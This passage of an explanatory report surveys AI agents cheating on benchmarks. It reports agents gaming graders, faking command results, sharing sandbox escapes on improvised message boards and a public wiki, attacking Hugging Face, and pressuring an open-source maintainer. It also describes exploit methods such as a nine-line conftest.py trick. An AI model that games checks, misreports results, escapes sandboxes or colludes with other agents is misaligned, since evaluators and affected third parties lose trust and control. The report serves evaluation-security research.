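If the agents had known how the grader worked, they would probably have just inflated their scores, like the agents in the previous section, and not broken in anywhere. This is a weak argument against having a judge, because without one OpenAI would have counted every calculated flag as a successful attack, the error that Wang and colleagues designed the judge to prevent. The agents also acted on what they believed about the grader, so they would presumably have behaved the same way if OpenAI had used the judge. The case does suggest that the prospect of being caught doesn't necessarily stop an agent from cheating. When the task had no honest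 solution, many agents tried to defeat the check instead.

The same belief explains why agents tampered with their records. METR found that agents had faked the result of a command in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, or about 7%. All the fakes it found were small tests. It saw no agent succeed in erasing the record of something it had already done, though it can't rule this out. The agents nearly always reasoned about fooling the automatic grader and rarely about hiding from people.

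OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ somewhat on how far the tampering got. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied for the investigation. OpenAI may be referring to a different set of logs, but it does not explain which. This matters for every case in this report because evaluators detect cheating mainly by reading transcripts.

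### What METR and Redwood could see

METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined the attack.

That rate is far higher than in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, where 14% of the agents used the exploit. But the agents on the board were not a typical sample. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to reach it.

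The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. The first transcripts they received, about 285 of them, covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. After they reported this gap, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. They then took 100 random messages from the board and traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced them, so the final data seem close to complete for the period they studied.

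OpenAI defined that period, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation was limited to seven agreed questions. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards or how the company responded. The investigators could not run the internal model themselves. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its decisions about drafting and redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

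A bigger problem is that the three investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for them to read. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the agents analyzing the transcript did not say plainly that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it lied in some of its analysis.

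METR's figure of 1,200 is more reliable than its figure of 700. The 1,200 figure comes largely from a plain text search for agents that had used the board, while the 700 figure depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what each agent was doing.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first announcement, OpenAI said the models were fixated on finding a solution for ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face's database to get test solutions. In its August summary, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but added that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the grader. METR thinks that learning how the grader worked was a stronger motive.

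METR's main evidence is an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the reasons each agent gave for joining, often more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
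| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two reasons were almost equally common, so this count alone does not show which was the main one. When METR had the model pick one main motive per agent, it chose wanting to understand the grader for about 60% of agents and wanting solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want the record of an earlier attempt either to copy its solution or to see how the grader had scored it.

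But METR's account fits the circumstances better. Many of these agents already had their flags and were confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen answer key would have been of little use to them. The difference also matters to evaluators. They can keep answers out of reach of agents that look for them, as Cursor did with its strict harness, but it is harder to remove an agent's interest in how its work will be graded.

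### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on a public website. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They told Reuters that they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the agents were taking a timed test and used the wiki to trade answers. Some received questions that others had already answered, so they could respond almost immediately.

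According to Willison's timeline, the first posts appeared on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. Because the moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Agents also posted ways around their sandbox's restrictions, and TechSpot reports that one agent confirmed using such a method 14 minutes after another had posted it.

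The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI because of the agents' names, the origin of the traffic and visits from internet addresses that OpenAI owns. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. The agents behaved in much the same way in both cases, even if the events were separate. Each time, agents that OpenAI had not connected to each other found a place where they could all write, and used it to share answers and ways out of the sandbox. The first posts on the wiki came less than two weeks after the first note on Artifactory. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had been improvising message boards since at least May.

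Reuters later reported that agents had used at least ten sites besides the German wiki, among them a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. OpenAI had not told the public about any of this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company had kept quiet about the German wiki for weeks. The harm was mostly spam that volunteers had to clear up, and was small compared with the break-in at Hugging Face. But these sites became known because outsiders looked for them, which suggests that the public record of such incidents is incomplete.

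### Incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Anthropic

Days after OpenAI's announcement, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to its *Incident Report*. The tests ran from 25 to 28 July and consisted of 122 attempts at two challenges, according to the technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took such action in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of runs for each model, these counts don't show which was more prone to such action.

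The most serious behaviour involved an open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to get malicious code into the project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not expected behaviour this severe and saw signs of new and possibly deceptive conduct.

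AISI had deliberately given these agents access to the open internet, so they did not have to escape from anything, and it had disabled some safeguards. It had also not told them explicitly what they were forbidden to do online, which Out-Law, a legal news service, lists among the factors that AISI thinks may have contributed. An explicit rule might have prevented some of this, but the Hugging Face case is a reason for doubt. ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to the intended flaw, and many of those agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope but did it anyway.

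AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, ended the tests, and had published its findings by 5 August. Anthropic had also published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July. Within about two weeks, two leading developers and a government evaluator had all disclosed real-world incidents from cybersecurity tests. One would expect trouble to appear first in such tests, because the agent's task is to break into something, and OpenAI and AISI ran theirs with safeguards turned down. For the same reason, the rates in this section are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI found in a later experiment that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that its customers get.

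### Consequences

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model, and it locked the model's weights away. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the run that set off the 27 June alert might well have ended that day.

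The first demands from outside OpenAI were for information. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies wanted more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident the day before. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the CEO, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the hack so that others could study it, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI published a long technical report in August, on the same day that METR published its own.

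Legal responsibility is less clear. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it. The security expert Marcus Hutchins points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking law depends on whether someone knowingly broke into a system, and OpenAI may never have intended to attack Hugging Face.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Los Angeles Times* (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This argument does not require OpenAI to have intended the attack. OpenAI's technical report may support the state's case, because in it OpenAI says that staff saw agents on the message board in late May and again in June, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered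 an earlier response.

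## The view that the benchmarks are at fault

Many of the people who build and check benchmarks blame the tests more than the agents. They argue that a benchmark is meant to measure a skill, so it is a bad test if an agent can pass without that skill. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and benchmark makers often don't show that theirs does. *Measuring what matters*, a review of language model benchmarks by the Oxford Internet Institute, found that only half came with a justification of their construct validity.

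CAISI takes a similar view, since its definition of cheating depends on what the evaluator meant to measure. The *Background* to its study of cheating adds that loopholes are unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions, because models that do the work may score lower than models that skip it.

Some graders are so weak that an agent can benefit without trying to cheat. Kang (2025) reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* that an agent that does nothing beats OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench, which tests how agents use tools in conversations. Fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified changed 24% of the rankings. A piece with the same title gives an example from WebArena, which tests how agents use websites. When asked how long a route would take, an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader accepted this although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

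CAISI's own logs also support this view. NIST reports successful cheating in 4.8% of logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark on which GPT-4o crashed a server with random data. That is 16 times the rate on Cybench. Several models found ways around the same few of the 15 tasks. If cheating depended only on the model, it would probably be spread more evenly across tasks.

### Attacking the benchmarks on purpose

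Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game*, tested how well ten popular benchmarks stand up to attack. The researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. The agent reads the benchmark's code and maps the places where the grader handles anything that a test-taker controls.
2. It searches for flaws, guided by eight patterns that the researchers drew from past cases of reward hacking.
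3. It writes an exploit that should get the highest possible score without solving any task, runs it, and improves it.

The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way, and it can use only information and actions that would be available to a model during a real test. BenchJack found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks. On nine of them, the exploit scored close to 100%. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one trick to work on all of them.

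| Pattern | What goes wrong | Where it enabled the main exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can interfere with grading | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the solution, in a file or online | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent controls | NetArena, AgentBench |
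| Prompt injection | The agent's answer contains text that sways an AI judge | None |
| Weak string matching | The grader looks for certain words or characters | WebArena |
| Logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task | MLE-Bench |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
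| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | None |

The exploit for SWE-bench Verified is nine lines long. The benchmark restores its test files before grading but leaves any new files in place. The test runner, pytest, automatically loads any conftest.py file it finds, so an agent can add one that changes every test's reported result to a pass.

BenchJack shows what an agent could do, which may be very different from what agents actually do. The total of 219 flaws is also less informative than it looks, because most flaws affect either one task or all of them. A single flaw that affects every task can ruin a benchmark, while dozens that affect one task each would barely change a score.

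The researchers then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds cut the share on these four from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained easy to exploit. Wang, Li and colleagues blame basic design choices that patches can't undo, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

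Zero here means that BenchJack found no further exploits, but a stronger agent might find some. A secure grader also doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. The main exploit for SWE-bench Pro interfered with grading, but the agents in Cursor's audit of the same benchmark mostly copied published fixes.

### Cheating by the harness and by the model

Other audits look for cheating in the records of real runs. In April 2026, DebugML, a group at the University of Pennsylvania, published the survey *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*. According to Superconductor, a company that has had the same problem in its own tests of coding agents, the survey found thousands of instances of cheating across at least 28 benchmark submissions.

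*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, the accompanying paper by Stein, Brown and colleagues, distinguishes cheating by the developer of a harness from cheating by the model. Developer cheating means that the harness gives the model answers, while model cheating means that the model itself looks up answers or overwrites tests. The researchers' tool, Meerkat, groups similar trajectories before an AI agent searches them, so that the agent can notice patterns that no single trajectory reveals. On Cybench, Meerkat found nearly four times as many examples of reward hacking as previous audits.

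Stein and colleagues take their main example of harness cheating from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on the command line. ForgeCode's submission topped the public leaderboard with a pass rate of 81.8%. They found that its harness gave the model instruction files, which contained the exact answers to two tasks. They then replaced the result of every attempt that referred to such a file with the result from the next-best submission using the same model. The pass rate fell to 71.7%, which would put the submission in 14th place.

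That correction may be too harsh. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so two tasks can account for only about 2 of the 10 points lost. The rest of the drop comes from attempts where the model referred to a file that may not have contained the answer. But even a few leaked answers are a serious problem for a leaderboard, because a reader would credit the model or the harness with skill that neither has. They also show that a score can be inflated even when the model has done nothing wrong.

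On 8 October 2026, Stewart (2026) announced Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief*. In this initiative, Epoch AI audits benchmarks to provide consistent information about their quality, and labels them "verified", "flawed" or "not enough info". The same newsletter mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's own benchmarks, which is based on a board game.

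### Impossible tasks

A test can also push agents towards cheating by setting tasks that have no honest solution. The best evidence comes from ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Per task, this makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

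(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Some of this effect is probably because agents work longer on hard tasks, which gave them more chance to find the board. But a factor of 47 is hard to explain unless the tasks themselves were a large part of the cause.

ExploitGym has impossible tasks because it uses real flaws, and some flaws can only crash a program. Others do even less. METR explains that PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board, gave up on the flaw in its task because the program discarded the faulty code's output without using it.

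Nobody knows exactly how many of the tasks are impossible. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post that draws on emails with ExploitGym's makers, gives their estimate that 60–70% can be solved in the standard set-up. That would leave roughly 270 to 360 impossible tasks, well above the 198 that OpenAI's models have never passed. The makers may be too pessimistic, but OpenAI's models may also have passed some impossible tasks by cheating, because its grader checked only the flag.

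As CAISI recounts, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested the effect of impossible tasks by making versions of common benchmarks in which a model could pass a task only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. Impossible tasks can therefore be useful if the evaluator includes them deliberately, but they are harmful if the evaluator doesn't know about them.

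### The repairs and what they cost

**Closing internet access** is the obvious way to stop agents from looking up answers. CAISI reports that when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, scores fell by about 15%. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the centre now runs coding tests fully offline. On security tests, it still lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because they have legitimate reasons to read documentation or use a public database of factored numbers. A test without these resources may underestimate what an agent could do in practice. But agents can exploit such exceptions, as they did at OpenAI, where they reached the internet through the server that let them install software.

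**Removing code history** has a smaller drawback, because an evaluator can delete only the changes made after the bug was reported. If those changes are left in, an agent can copy answers from them. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose makers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the version history. On its own benchmark, Superconductor found evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 attempts by Grok 4.5. In one, the agent noticed that the main version of the project already had the feature it was supposed to build, and copied it. Removing earlier history as well would be safer, but programmers often use it to understand why code is written as it is.

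According to R&D World, METR found in 2025 that models hacked the reward in every attempt at certain tasks where the scoring function was visible. CAISI suggests adding hidden tests with different values, which would catch code that only returns the expected answers. But a hidden test is unfair if it checks for something the task description never mentions, because an agent can then fix the bug correctly and still fail.

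This problem contributed to the retirement of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped using in February 2026 after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it checked. Wang, Li and colleagues describe these as tests that wrong solutions could pass. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) instead reports that many of them rejected correct solutions, and that models had seen some of the problems in training. A task whose tests reject correct solutions is close to impossible, because an agent may be able to pass only if it knows what the tests expect. The benchmark had used three annotators per task, but this was evidently not enough to prevent flawed tests.

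**Reading trajectories** can catch tricks that no one anticipated. CAISI uses several AI reviewers and gives them the intended solution and examples of what to flag. It prefers reviewers that flag too much at first, because people can discard false alarms but would never see missed cases. The method is slow and expensive on long runs. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack used around $300 worth of computing per trajectory and still could not rule out mistakes. More computing does help. When Stein and colleagues increased their agent's reasoning thirteenfold on a hard case involving misuse, its chance of detecting the problem rose from 10% to 50%. Review also comes after the fact, so it can't undo a break-in, although it can correct the score.

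**Stating and enforcing rules.** CAISI found that some of its instructions were missing or too broad. On Cybench, it had never told models not to look up flags. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up any information, although human researchers would normally download a program's source code to study it. The new instructions allow this, but forbid reading about the flaw or finding ready-made attacks. They also state that an attempt will fail if it doesn't use the specified flaw. CAISI recommends listing only rules that evaluators intend to enforce, with an AI judge if necessary, because a model can gain by ignoring a rule that isn't enforced.

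The simplest way to prove that a task can be solved is to produce a working solution, but someone has to do that work. Careful checking takes many hours. According to *every benchmark is broken*, an account of an AI-assisted audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each of that benchmark's 89 tasks, or about 267 hours in total. The makers also had an agent try to cheat on every task, and they still acknowledged that flaws might remain. BenchJack later got a near-perfect score on the benchmark. Tasks in ExploitGym are even harder to check, because failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. OpenAI says that at the scale of its training runs, unstable systems and small configuration errors make it difficult to guarantee that every problem has the intended solution.

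**Letting the agent report failure.** On most benchmarks, an agent that correctly says a task is impossible gets the same score as one that gives a wrong answer. Evaluators could give it partial credit. Suppose a correct report earns *r* points, a pass earns 1, and a cheat goes undetected with probability *q*. An agent that is certain the task is impossible, and cares only about its score, should report it if

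*r* > *q*.

If the grader catches no cheats, *q* is 1 and no partial credit is enough. If it catches nine in ten, 0.2 points is enough. So this option works best alongside a secure grader. But agents may give up too easily. With *r* at 0.5, an agent that is 60% sure a task is impossible expects 0.3 points from reporting it, so it should keep trying only if its chance of success is above 30%. The evaluator also needs to know which tasks really are impossible, which brings back the previous problem. And someone has to read the reports, which nobody did with the agents' complaints in Google DeepMind's experiment.

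Any of these repairs can make new scores incomparable with old ones. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, changed its rubric (the criteria for grading) in version 1.1, and Cognition launched version 2.0 on 27 October 2026. When the criteria change, a model's score can rise or fall without any change in its ability, so a fair comparison requires running the older models again. CAISI suggests that benchmark makers publish a standard specification of what agents may do and which tools they get. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts.

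### When agents break clear rules

Better tests would not solve the whole problem, because agents also broke rules that evaluators had stated plainly. This happened in both ExploitGym and Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, so the evaluators' wording cannot explain either case. METR adds that the ExploitGym agents were told that other approaches would fail. An impossible task may explain why an agent looked for another way to pass, but the agent could have stopped instead.

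Closing one route can also lead agents to another. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt its package server, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the paths that agents had exploited, and restricted the requests they could make. Agents then began putting their messages in folder names instead of files. On 9 July, one agent got past the network controls through other parts of the same server.

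People who blame the benchmarks have a reasonable answer to this. OpenAI had patched a design in which thousands of supposedly isolated agents shared one server, and BenchJack's results suggest that patches to such a design tend to fail. OpenAI eventually removed the server from that research environment. On this view, evaluators should treat an agent as a potential attacker from the start, however well it has behaved.

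But flaws in a test can't explain why models behave differently when they face the same flaws. In Cursor's study, closing the leaks lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score far more than Opus 4.6's. Both models had the same opportunities in the standard harness, so the difference must come largely from the models. Cheating needs both an opening and an agent that finds and uses it, and CAISI's *Conclusion* (2025) warns that better agents may find openings that today's audits miss.

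The two parts of the problem need different remedies. A strict harness can make a score believable even if the agent would have cheated given the chance, so a clean run in one is weak evidence that the agent would behave well elsewhere. CAISI treats models' willingness to violate the spirit of their instructions as a separate issue that matters for real-world use.

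## The view that training teaches models to cheat

Some agents exploit loopholes far more than others. Many researchers, including some at the companies that build the models, blame reinforcement learning. During this training, a model attempts a huge number of tasks that resemble benchmark tasks, and the programs that grade them have similar flaws. A model that earned high scores by cheating in training will probably try to cheat on a benchmark too.

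### How a rare cheat becomes a habit

The argument has five steps:

1. The model attempts the same task many times. It chooses its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ, and now and then one of them takes a shortcut.
2. A grader scores each attempt. It usually looks only at the result, so an undetected cheat scores as well as an honest solution.
3. The training program adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. It can't tell which actions deserved the credit, so it strengthens a search for hidden files along with good programming.
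4. The model now cheats a little more often, which gives the training program more successful cheats to strengthen.
5. After training, an evaluator gives the model a similar task, and the model tries what worked before.

Suppose a model is training on hard tasks. It works honestly in 99% of its attempts, and 5% of those pass. In the remaining 1% it uses a trick that always passes. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 50 pass honestly and 10 pass by cheating, so cheats are 1% of the attempts but 17% of the passes. Now take a crude form of training, in which the next version of the model copies the mix of successful attempts:

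| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 16.8% | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 81.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.1% |

Someone watching only the score would see a large improvement, even though the model has almost stopped solving the tasks. Real training moves in the same direction, but in much smaller steps.

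Let *h* be the chance that an honest attempt passes and *q* the chance that a cheat passes undetected. Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by *q*/*h*, here 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, so cheating spreads whenever

*q* > *h*.

How fast cheating spreads therefore depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, the same trick would grow only from 1% to about 2% of attempts in three rounds. A grader that catches 90% of cheats would be good enough for those easy tasks, but the hard ones would need a grader that catches more than 95%. On an impossible task, *h* is zero, so every pass is a cheat and training can only strengthen cheating.

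The illustration leaves out that reinforcement learning also makes models better at honest work, which is why developers use it. If *h* rises quickly enough, cheating may never become common.

### Leaks in the training tasks

Developers have described many flaws in their training tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a project that trains groups of agents together, audited its training environments before starting but still needed 305 fixes during the run, across 114 code repositories. One public collection of tasks revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another exposed the official solution through version history.

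*Maco-RL* (2026) reports the same kind of cheating in training and in testing. Its models retrieved fixes from version histories, or copied missing code from other places in the sandbox, both on training tasks and on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. This association is consistent with a habit carried over from training, but it is weak evidence of one, because the same leaks were present in both settings. A model could have found them in testing without having learned to exploit them in training.

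*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) accepts the general argument and warns that training can reinforce reward hacking and raise scores without improving performance. The developers had an agent attack their training environments and kept repairing them until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit.

### OpenAI's review of its own training

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the reasoning and actions in millions of past attempts. OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

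The review found cheating that had earned rewards in training. One agent had to recreate a software library it could not see, although it could send the library inputs and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw in this testing tool that let it write files to the machine where the library was stored. It then copied the original into its submission and received a high reward.

Another agent had to change the "updated" time of a post on a test social media site to a particular value, but the site had no way to do this. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time directly. The agent arguably did what the instructions asked, but the reward also strengthened the habit of breaking into the surrounding system when the proper tools don't work, which is close to what agents later did on ExploitGym.

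OpenAI then measured how often such behaviour occurred during a training run that contributed to the internal model behind most of the attack. Out-of-bounds probing of the environment became more common over the charted part of the run. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the rate of serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply.

The messages may have come from training in delegation rather than from cheating. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and it believes that agents without the tool generalised from this and improvised their own channels. The internal model also had direct practice, because OpenAI was training it while the first message board and the unintended route to the internet existed. OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence. Only the fourth pattern, adopting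 goals from other agents, has no obvious source in the training OpenAI describes.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, extends the argument by claiming that training for success gives a model goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to do the sorts of things that worked before, and to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general. The attack fits this description well, but it would also fit a model that was just extremely persistent, so the attack alone can't show that training gave the model such broad goals.

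OpenAI's review is good evidence that training rewarded cheating, but it shows only an association between those rewards and the later behaviour. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a similar run that did not reward cheating. The rates may have risen because the model became more capable, or because later tasks were harder or more often broken. OpenAI also chose which run to present and which part of it to chart. It concludes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in its cybersecurity tests.

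### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Comparing different models on identical tasks avoids some of these problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on building data pipelines, analysing logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. An agent can do every task honestly, and the benchmark scores correctness and cheating separately. In one task, extracting certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers intended for the grader and copied them in two steps.

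The most useful comparison is between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1-Zero. They have the same architecture and the same pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of its attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 8.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and R1-Zero cheated more on all four kinds of work.

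Thaman found a difference in the same direction at three other companies. In each pair below, Thaman considers the second model's training more dominated by reinforcement learning for reasoning. The harder versions take more work to complete honestly but offer the same opportunities to cheat.

| Pair | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero | 0.6% and 13.9% | 3.9% and 22.3% |
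| GPT-4o and o3 | 0.9% and 11.8% | 4.1% and 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 0.8% and 4.6% | 3.6% and 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0% and 3.9% | 1.8% and 8.2% |

All of this evidence is correlational. Thaman describes even the DeepSeek pair as an observational comparison, because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did after pretraining. V3 was trained on example answers, which may have taught it to follow instructions properly. If so, part of the gap exists because R1-Zero lacked that training, and reinforcement learning explains less of the gap than it appears to. The other three pairs are weaker evidence, since the models in each pair can also differ in capability and training data. One pair from one company is also weak evidence for a claim about reinforcement learning in general.

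The exact figures also need some caution. Thaman ran each model on ten instances of each kind of work, with six steps in each, so a single cheat among the 60 scored steps should produce a rate of about 1.7%. V3's reported rates for the four kinds are all between 0.4% and 0.8%, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers, even after adding the 35 longer runs that each model completed. Rounding can't explain a gap of 13 points, but the small differences among the models with the lowest rates mean little.

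Reinforcement learning does not inevitably produce a model that cheats often. Thaman counts it as one part of the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet that model never cheated on the standard tasks. Whether it does presumably depends on what the graders accept and what else the developer trains the model to do.

### Qwen's training with and without a blocker

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes closer to an experiment. It describes training an open-weight model to fix real bugs. The team took the usual precautions of disconnecting each local copy of a project from the online original and removing the branches and tags that might contain the fix. Late in training, the agent started to get around these precautions by reconnecting the copy to GitHub, which hosted the original, or by downloading the project's history with other commands.

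*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, distinguishes leaks built into an environment from shortcuts a model has to learn to reach. The shortcuts are harder for developers to anticipate. Checking the environment before training would not have found Qwen's problem, because the fix was on another computer and the agent was not yet looking there.

The team did not want to cut off the internet entirely, so it blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a networking tool such as git or curl, and showed the agent a message that the action was prohibited. It then compared the model's progress on SWE-bench Verified with and without this blocker. Without the blocker, the agent learned to retrieve the answers using various git commands. The team inspected trajectories from the run with the blocker by hand and found that cheating had effectively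 disappeared. In that run, the agent also learned to work for longer, and its average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130.

This is causal evidence, because the team changed one feature of the training and the behaviour changed. But it supports only the claim that agents cheat during training if they have a way to. It would be surprising if they kept using a route that the software blocked. To find out whether the rewards left a lasting habit, someone would have to put both trained models in the same unprotected environment and count how often each cheats. The report's comparison does not include that step. The team also links the new tricks to the model's growing capability, so the tricks may result as much from skill as from reward.

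### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Training may teach models something more general than a set of tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether training makes a model act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which the paper calls reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developer's intentions behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developer intended.

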